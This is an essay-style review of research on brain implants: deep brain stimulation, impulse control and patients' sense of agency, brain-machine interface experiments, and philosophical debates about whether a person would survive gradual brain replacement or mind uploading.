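Impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping or sexual behaviour, are a more common threat to autonomy in Parkinson's disease. A compulsive gambler places each bet deliberately but may wish not to gamble at all. Dopamine drugs can cause these disorders, and patients usually take lower doses after surgery, so it is hard to separate the effects of stimulation from those of the reduced medication.

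The German Society of Neurology's guideline, *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, describes a study of 217 patients who received stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus. Of the 23 who had an impulse control disorder before surgery, 22 had recovered completely a year later, but eight patients developed a new one. Mednet's *DBS bij patiënten met Parkinson en gedragsproblemen* reports that stimulation plus medical treatment also reduced the behavioural side effects of medication in EARLYSTIM, a randomised trial. But everyone in the trial knew who had received stimulation, and this kind of comparison can't separate the effect of stimulation from that of lower drug doses.

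The drugs probably explain much of the improvement. The review *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* describes a year-long comparison of patients who had surgery with patients who did not. The severity of impulse control disorders did not differ significantly between the two groups in the long term, and lower drug doses largely accounted for the early improvement after surgery. When new addictive behaviour appears, the likely causes include misplacing an electrode and not reducing medication enough.

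Stimulation may affect a different kind of impulsivity. *In Parkinson's disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation* tested 20 patients on and off medication, with their stimulators on and off. With both treatments on, the patients were worse at holding back a hasty response. Neither treatment changed how much evidence they gathered before deciding, or how willing they were to wait for a larger reward. With only 20 patients, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on either measure.

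The review similarly suggests, based on computational models, that stimulation mainly speeds up responses, while the drugs change how people weigh rewards and risks. If that is right, stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus usually interferes with control over when someone acts, and the drugs are more likely to change what the person wants. There are exceptions, such as the man who became manic.

### More control over life, less over the device

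*Proceedings of the Seventh Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* cites Gisquet's claim that some patients find deep brain stimulation disruptive because they lose control of their illness and their lives.

Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, questioned 52 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and three and six months after it. Each person rated how much control they had over their life from 0 to 10, with 0 meaning as little as someone in a coma. They also rated how much control they wanted over the stimulator's settings. After surgery, patients felt more in control of their lives but wanted less control over the device, although the researchers had expected both ratings to rise.

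Interviews with 39 of them help to explain this. Before surgery, 54 per cent gave reasons for leaving the settings entirely to the doctors, and six months after it 77 per cent did. They trusted the team, were satisfied with how the stimulator was working, or feared harming themselves. The share who wanted to be mainly in charge of the settings fell from 49 to 31 per cent. (Many people gave reasons on both sides.)

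The changes in control were not related to how much a patient's movement had improved. But the researchers measured movement only a month after surgery, with medication withheld, which may not reflect how well patients moved in daily life five months later. The study also had no comparison group. At six months, 36 per cent of those interviewed still said that relying on other people, God, medication or the stimulator reduced their control in some way, about as many as before surgery.

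The abstract *Deep brain stimulation enhances control and restores valued personality characteristics* concludes that data from patients refute the claim that stimulation causes a loss of control. This conclusion is too strong, because Merner and colleagues' results count against the claim that patients typically lose control, but not against the claim that some do.

### Freedom through a device that someone else adjusts

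Fourteen of de Haan and colleagues' 18 patients with OCD felt freer after stimulation. When asked about freedom, they talked about studying, caring for a sick parent and depending less on other people. One man had felt that his compulsion was a dictator that decided what he did in every waking hour, but after stimulation he could sit outside a café.

None of the patients controlled the current from moment to moment. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert point out that a patient can stop taking a drug at any time but depends largely on a doctor to adjust a stimulator. One man felt he couldn't emigrate to join his son because he needed the hospital. Most of the others did not feel dependent on the hospital and were more likely to worry that the device might fail. One woman said stimulation felt natural because the brain already uses electricity.

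The patients gained some of their freedom by exercising less conscious control. Before stimulation, they had to pay full attention to every step of a ritual and start again if anything distracted them. After stimulation, some realised that they had closed a door or window without thinking about it. A few wondered whether they had done it properly, but most welcomed the change. Having to supervise every movement had been part of the illness, so it is not surprising that they could feel free without supervising the device.

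The interviews are better evidence about the sense of agency than about autonomy. Stimulation also made many patients less inclined to worry about changes in themselves, including unwelcome ones. Some became more aggressive in traffic and did not realise it until others told them. Someone who has not noticed a change cannot decide whether it fits their values. As with changes in personality, some of these effects may come from relief from anxiety, and so could follow any treatment that relieves it.

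### Devices that act unnoticed

A closed-loop device might make it harder to tell whether the patient or the device caused a change, because it adjusts its stimulation in response to the patient's brain activity. Suppose someone with depression hears bad news and feels better an hour later. They may have come to terms with the news, or their implant may have detected a pattern linked to low mood and increased the current. Constant stimulation would not have changed in response to their mood.

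Merner and colleagues describe a study in which Klein and colleagues asked people with stimulators for depression or OCD about closed-loop devices. Most did not want sole or primary control over their stimulation and preferred to leave the settings to their clinical team. The participants' own devices were not closed-loop, so they could only imagine using one.

Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six people with epilepsy who had used an implant that recorded from the surface of the cortex. When it detected signs of a coming seizure, a hand-held unit warned them with lights and sounds. The implant did not stimulate the brain, so the patients still decided what to do. Four felt more confident or more in control. One woman among them could now bake and shower safely, and said of the device, "it became me". She also felt that nothing could stop her,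 which Gilbert and colleagues treat as a possible distortion of her sense of what she could do. A fifth patient ignored the warnings.

The sixth felt she had no control. She had coped with epilepsy by pretending it didn't exist, but the unit was "always beeping and always red". She felt ill all the time and became depressed. The implant caused distress because she could not stop noticing it, although it had not changed her brain activity or made any decision for her.

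An implant that acts silently would avoid that problem, and people may well find it easier to live with. It could still be worse for their autonomy, because they would have less opportunity to object to what it did. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes a trial that could help separate these effects. Patients with depression receive closed-loop stimulation in one period and fixed, intermittent stimulation in another, without knowing which is which. If the researchers also asked about agency in each period, they could find out whether it matters to patients that the device responds to them.

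### Giving the wrong feedback on purpose

Interviews depend on how people interpret their lives as a whole. In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) instead asked one man about individual movements, several hundred times. A spinal cord injury had left him unable to move his hands. An array of 96 electrodes recorded activity in the hand area of his motor cortex, and a computer used the recordings to work out which of four movements he was attempting, such as opening or closing his hand. Electrodes on his forearm then stimulated the muscles to produce the movement.

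In the experiment, his real arm was hidden beneath a screen that showed a virtual one. On some trials the virtual hand, the muscle stimulation or both produced the movement he had been told to make. On others they produced the opposite, such as closing the hand when he was trying to open it. The researchers kept the virtual hand still when they tested only the muscle stimulation, and used stimulation that produced no movement when they tested only the virtual hand. After each trial he said whether he had generated the movement and how confident he was.

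| Movement he saw | Movement he felt | Trials he judged his own |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Uninformative | 93.8% |
| Opposite | Uninformative | 5.2% |
| Uninformative | Intended | 97.5% |
| Uninformative | Opposite | 8.8% |
| Intended | Intended | 100% |
| Opposite | Intended | 68.9% |
| Intended | Opposite | 52.2% |
| Opposite | Opposite | 7.6% |

The participant's brain activity triggered the movements through a computer and a muscle stimulator, which did work his spinal cord could no longer do. He accepted nearly all the movements that matched his intention as his own, but rejected most of those opposite to what he intended. His sense of agency therefore depended much more on whether the movement matched his intention than on whether the link between them was biological.

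When sight and feeling conflicted, feeling had more influence. Earlier studies had usually altered only what people saw. In one of these, *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) also found that mismatched feedback reduced the sense of agency, except when the feedback corrected a poorly controlled action. This exception makes sense if people compare the result with what they meant to do rather than with what the computer detected.

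Feedback also affected the man's actual control. The computer identified his intention more accurately when he felt the intended movement. When he felt the opposite movement, activity in his motor cortex shifted towards the movement his hand was making. So the same feedback can strengthen or weaken both the sense of agency and actual control, even though one can occur without the other.

The man may, however, have worked out his answers by reasoning. If he tried to open his hand and it closed, he could infer that something had interfered, whatever the movement felt like. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2025) used a less direct measure with the same man. He squeezed a ball while watching a clock, then reported when he had intended to move or when his hand had moved. He placed movements about 170 milliseconds earlier when he had intended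 them than when the researchers triggered them without his intention. When the computer detected his intention but produced no movement, he placed the intention about 200 milliseconds earlier than when movement followed. Intention and movement thus seemed closer together in time when both occurred, even with a machine connecting them. This pattern would be hard to produce by reasoning about whose movement it was, though the perceived timing of an action is only an indirect sign of agency.

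His answers also depended on what his brain was doing before the hand moved. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the trials in which sight and feeling conflicted. His motor cortex had a rhythm of about eight cycles a second, and its position in the cycle a quarter of a second before the movement helped to predict whether he would call the movement his own. On one influential theory, the brain predicts the result of an action and compares the prediction with what happens. Bertoni and colleagues suggest that the rhythm helps to convey the prediction, though a correlation can't establish this.

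All three studies tested the same man, who was highly practised, still had some feeling in his arm, and may have learnt to recognise particular patterns of stimulation. Even so, one case is enough to show that a person can have a sense of agency over a movement when an artificial device links the intention to the movement. Bertoni and colleagues found a related effect in healthy people using scalp electrodes.

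The machine carried a command from the man's brain to his muscles. His brain still formed the intention, received the feedback and compared the two. Nobody has yet replaced that part of the process in a person.

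## Whether a person would survive gradual replacement or uploading

To consider survival on its own, one has to grant that surgeons could replace every part of a brain with artificial duplicates, including the parts that form intentions, and that whoever woke up would be conscious. It would still be an open question whether that was the person who had gone in for the first operation. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, separates the question of survival from the question of consciousness by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. By organizational invariance, the twin has the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead.

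### Kurzweil's argument from existing implants

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2012), in *This is your brain on neural implants*, an excerpt from his book *How to Create a Mind*, begins with operations that surgeons already perform. His argument has three premises:

1. When surgeons give someone a cochlear implant or an implant for Parkinson's disease, they replace a very small part of the brain, and the patient is still the same person.
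2. Replacing another small part, in a way that preserves the brain's patterns and connections, would again leave the same person.
3. Enough of these operations would replace the whole brain.

If all three are true, the person still exists when nothing biological is left in the brain.

Premise 1 is right that patients with implants survive as the same people, but wrong that their operations replaced parts of the brain. A cochlear implant does some of the work of hair cells in the ear, and a deep brain stimulator replaces nothing. Surgeons have therefore not begun the series of replacements that premise 2 is meant to continue. People have survived the removal of an appendix, a kidney or a leg, but that is no reason to think they could survive the removal of the head. Everyone with an implant has kept a living brain. If that is what makes them the same person, their survival is not evidence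 of what would happen once surgeons started replacing it.

Kurzweil also supports premise 2 by arguing that bodies already replace themselves. Neurons last, but he says their molecules are replaced within a month. He concludes that a person is a slowly changing pattern, with matter flowing through it like water through a river.

Kurzweil also describes a case that challenges this conclusion. While you sleep, someone scans your brain and builds You 2, who has your memories and character. In the morning you meet You 2, and someone asks you whether your old body can now be discarded. You would refuse, and Kurzweil agrees that You 2 is not you. Yet he admits that the person at the end of a gradual replacement would be equivalent to You 2. If a person were just a pattern, You 2 would have been you when the copying finished. Kurzweil therefore needs something besides the pattern, and his comparison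 with the turnover of molecules suggests that this is the unbroken process that carries the pattern forward.

Olson raises another problem for the pattern view in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*. He argues that a pattern can't change, any more than the number seventeen can, whereas people do change, for example when they fall asleep and wake up. Mandik compares a mind to a novel, which is still one story however many copies the publisher prints. Schneider replies that a program or story is abstract and outside time, so a mind could at most be a running instance of a program. Schneider's reply seems right, and one instance can end while another just like it keeps running.

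### Chalmers on gradual and destructive uploading

Chalmers has a better argument for premise 2. In it, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job, so after 100 months the whole brain is silicon. If Dave is the same person after each month as before it, he is the same person at the end, because identity carries over from step to step. Anyone who thinks Dave has died must say in which month. Dividing that month's replacement into smaller steps would then lead to a single neuron whose replacement killed him, which is hard to believe.

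One reply is that survival comes in degrees, or that halfway through there is no fact about whether Dave still exists. Mogensen's account of fading experience has a similar structure. Chalmers objects that, if so, the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might be gradually killing us too. This objection works only if replacing brain tissue with silicon is no different from replacing molecules in a living cell. Someone who thinks that living tissue matters will deny this, since ordinary turnover leaves the tissue alive.

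Chalmers is less sure that a person would survive uploading by a scan that destroys the brain. Suppose the scan instead left Dave unharmed, so that both the original, BioDave, and the upload, DigiDave, existed. We would naturally say that BioDave is Dave and should keep his house and friends. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could make DigiDave Dave.

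An optimist can say that Dave survives as whichever later person is most closely related to him, so DigiDave is Dave only when BioDave is gone. Chalmers prefers to say that Dave splits and in some sense survives as both, although he is not numerically identical to either. Chalmers also argues in the optimist's favour that if Dave could survive replacement over 100 months, he could presumably survive it over hours, then minutes, then seconds, and it isn't obvious why instant replacement should be different. He thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages are vital to passing identity on, so Dave might survive gradual replacement but not instant replacement.

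Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading too, but would hesitate before trying it. Other philosophers are divided about a similar case, in which a machine destroys a person's body and rebuilds it elsewhere from new matter. In a 2009 survey, 38 per cent leaned towards the view that the person would survive, and 31 per cent towards the view that they would die.

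### Does the speed of replacement matter?

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that gradual replacement has no advantage. They compare three procedures that end with exactly the same artificial brain. In gradual replacement, artificial neurons take over a few at a time. In instant replacement, each artificial neuron first records what its living neighbour does, and then a master switch makes them all take over at once. In scan-and-copy, technicians freeze, slice and scan the brain and use the data to build the artificial one.

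Instant replacement and scan-and-copy differ mainly in distance. An artificial neuron might sit 10 to 100 micrometres from the cell it replaces, while a scanned copy might be across the room. Wiley and Koene see no reason why a person should survive a move of micrometres but not of metres. They add that the shifts across the whole brain total hundreds of kilometres, but this total proves little, because a crowd of a thousand people moves only one step when each person takes one step to the left.

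Gradual and instant replacement differ in speed, but even gradual replacement would require surgeons to replace about 10,000 neurons every second to finish in 100 days. Wiley and Koene think any speed limit for survival would be arbitrary. They conclude that a person survives either all three procedures or none, and they favour the view that a person survives all three.

Their argument relies heavily on the final brains being identical, but identical objects can have different histories. Olson points out that a replica of the Rosetta Stone could match it atom for atom without being the stone carved in the second century BC. He also imagines two societies that each own a scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The Austrian society wants to bring Wittgenstein back, while the British one wants only a replica, so that Wittgenstein himself is spared their questions. Both would have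 to do exactly the same thing, so if uploading from a scan preserved the person, there would be no difference between reviving Wittgenstein and copying him. Olson accepts that no such case seems possible for gradual uploading.

Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* explains why the speed of replacement might matter. An object persists partly by causing its own later states, a process philosophers call immanent causation. A car can survive the replacement of all its parts over many years. But if mechanics scrapped every part and assembled the same model from new ones, the owner would have a new car, because the old parts would have played no role in producing the new car's state.

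Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part changes per unit of time, three parts are new at any moment once the process is under way, and the other 97 produce the object's next state. The number of established parts falls to 85 at five changes per unit, to 70 at ten, and to zero if all 100 parts change at once.

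Weber does not say how long a chip would take to become an established part of a brain, and an exact duplicate would do its full job from the first moment, so the percentages mean little. A simpler version of the argument does not depend on chips taking time to become established. Gradual replacement leaves most of the brain that was active a moment ago in place to produce what happens next, while instant replacement leaves none of it.

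At some intermediate speeds of replacement, it would be indeterminate whether the person survived. Weber answers that the same is true of cars and trees, and we don't conclude that speed is irrelevant to whether they survive. This is a good reason to reject Wiley and Koene's claim that preferring gradual replacement is a fallacy, but it doesn't prove that anyone would survive gradual replacement. That depends on whether people persist through the replacement of their parts as cars do.

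### Four views of survival

The table applies four views to a single sequence of cases. Apart from the cochlear implant, the devices are artificial duplicates that surgeons install gradually. "Half the brain" means one cerebral hemisphere, without the brainstem. In the last case, the scan destroys the original brain and body.

| | Psychological continuity | Animalism | Narrative identity | Physical continuity |
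|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | Survives | Survives | Story continues | Survives |
| Artificial hippocampus | Survives | Survives | Story continues | Survives |
| Half the brain | Survives | Survives | Story continues | Survives |
| Whole brain | Survives | Disputed | Story continues | Survives |
| Scanned copy | Survives, on some versions, if there is only one copy | Dies | Story continues but may be false | Dies |

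The physical continuity column, which follows Weber, would change if surgeons replaced the parts all at once. The person would then die at the whole-brain stage, and replacing half the brain in one operation might be a borderline case.

**Psychological continuity.** Weir (2024) explains in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that, on Derek Parfit's theory, an upload would be you only if a chain of psychological connections linked you to it and nobody else had the same connection to you. Replacing parts of the brain with duplicates would leave the chain intact. But if a new hemisphere changed someone's abilities and character, there might be no definite answer about whether they were the same person.

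Versions of this view differ on whether a person would survive as a scanned copy. In some, any causal link between earlier and later mental states is enough. In others, the same brain must continue to exist, and Weber thinks these versions have the best claim to be the standard view.

The condition that nobody else has the same connection leads to a strange result. If technicians load your scan onto one computer, the upload is you, but if they also load it onto a second, neither upload is you, even though the second computer has no effect on the first. Parfit thought it would be absurd to fear the second upload as one fears death, and concluded that identity is not what matters. Weir points out that this is awkward for people who hope to escape death by uploading, because the theory on which they would survive uploading also implies that they should not care whether the person on the computer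 is them. They could still care about having a successor with their memories and plans, but Parfit thought this would matter much less than we usually think survival does.

**Animalism** is the view that each of us is a human organism. Olson argues that you can't move an organism by sending information about it, any more than you can send a dog by telegraph. A scan might leave the organism unharmed or destroy it, but either way the organism does not go to the computer.

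Animalists disagree about whether a person could survive replacement of the whole brain. Weber notes that on the standard version of animalism, the brain is not essential to the organism, so a person could survive its replacement. Hermida (2023), in *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism*, gives a reason to doubt this. The brainstem coordinates breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and Hermida thinks it also produces the most basic feelings. If an organism lives only while it regulates itself, replacing the brainstem with a device may end its life even if the body keeps working, depending on whether the device is part of the organism.

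In *Animalism and Brains*, Pruss (2007) argues that a prosthesis is never part of an animal. He defines a prosthesis as a device that does some or all of a body part's work but that the body neither nourishes nor maintains. A contact lens does some of the eye's focusing, yet nobody thinks it is part of the body. If a roomful of machinery replaced a patient's heart, the patient would not grow to fill the room. If a motor then failed and an athletic doctor turned the shaft by hand, the doctor would not become part of the patient. People can also lease or sell a prosthesis, and a court could order a bankrupt man to sell an artificial leg made of gold but not his living leg.

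The ownership argument is the weakest because it concerns what the law allows, and a court might refuse to repossess a device that someone needed to stay alive. Pruss's definition also leaves open whether a device that the body nourished and maintained would be part of the animal, and a sufficiently advanced artificial neuron might be such a device.

If Pruss is right that ordinary devices do not become part of the organism, each operation in a gradual replacement removes part of the person and adds to the machinery that supports what remains. Kurzweil's comparison with natural turnover then fails, because new molecules do become part of the organism. Pruss thinks a human animal might survive the replacement of everything except its brain, since the brain's functions are probably more complex than those of the rest of the body combined.

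Some animalists are more optimistic about replacing the brain. Francescotti (2021) discusses two of their theories in *Animalism with Psychology*. Langford holds that either biological or psychological continuity is enough for survival, so a person could start as an animal and later stop being one. Madden judges survival by how many characteristic human capacities continue, from digestion to recognising faces. Both theories seem to allow someone to survive the replacement of organic parts with inorganic ones.

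On the **narrative identity** view, an artificial hippocampus matters most. If it preserved old memories but couldn't form new ones, the patient would survive but could add little to their life story. An exact duplicate of the original hippocampus would avoid this, and someone with a fully artificial brain could continue their story as before.

A scanned copy could also tell the original person's life story and sincerely believe it. Marya Schechtman requires that such a story fit the facts, but this doesn't settle whether the copy is the same person, because we would already need to know that to say whether the copy really attended the school it remembers. A narrative theory can explain how the parts of a life belong together, but not whether the original and the copy are one person or two.

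### What patients can add

All four views imply that everyone who has an implant today has survived, so their survival is not evidence for one view over another. Reports about identity from patients and their families might seem more informative.

Families usually go on treating the patient as the same person, even after large changes. When Adrian's wife complained that he was not the man she had married, she did not mean that her husband had died. Wiley and Koene write that when people have half the brain removed to treat epilepsy, their doctors and families say without hesitation that they survived. Chalmers predicts that people would react the same way to friends with partly artificial brains, and that believing these friends had died would come to seem "faintly ridiculous".

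The clinical record makes this prediction about attitudes plausible, but attitudes can't settle whether the person survives. In Kurzweil's own example, you quietly disappear and your friends and family happily accept You 2, a copy who he says is not you. They would react the same way if you had survived.

The epilepsy operation is better evidence than family attitudes, because patients lose the use of half the brain. It suggests that a person can survive with one hemisphere. However, no device replaces the lost half, so the operation can't show whether an artificial hemisphere could help keep someone in existence if the remaining living hemisphere were also gone.

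Some patients feel estranged from themselves after deep brain stimulation, but their complaints make sense only if they are still the people who had the operation. A perfect copy would feel no estrangement, even though it had only replaced the original, because it would have the same character and memories. You 2, for example, wakes up delighted with the new body. Whether someone feels estranged is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the original person has survived.

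Current implants also leave the brain almost entirely intact, and doctors can usually switch them off. When a stimulator stops, the tremor may return within minutes, but the patient remains conscious. Someone with a fully artificial brain would have no living brain to keep working if the artificial one stopped. When the maker of Argus II withdrew its support, users risked losing their artificial sight. A person whose whole brain depended on a manufacturer's support could lose all mental function if that support ended.
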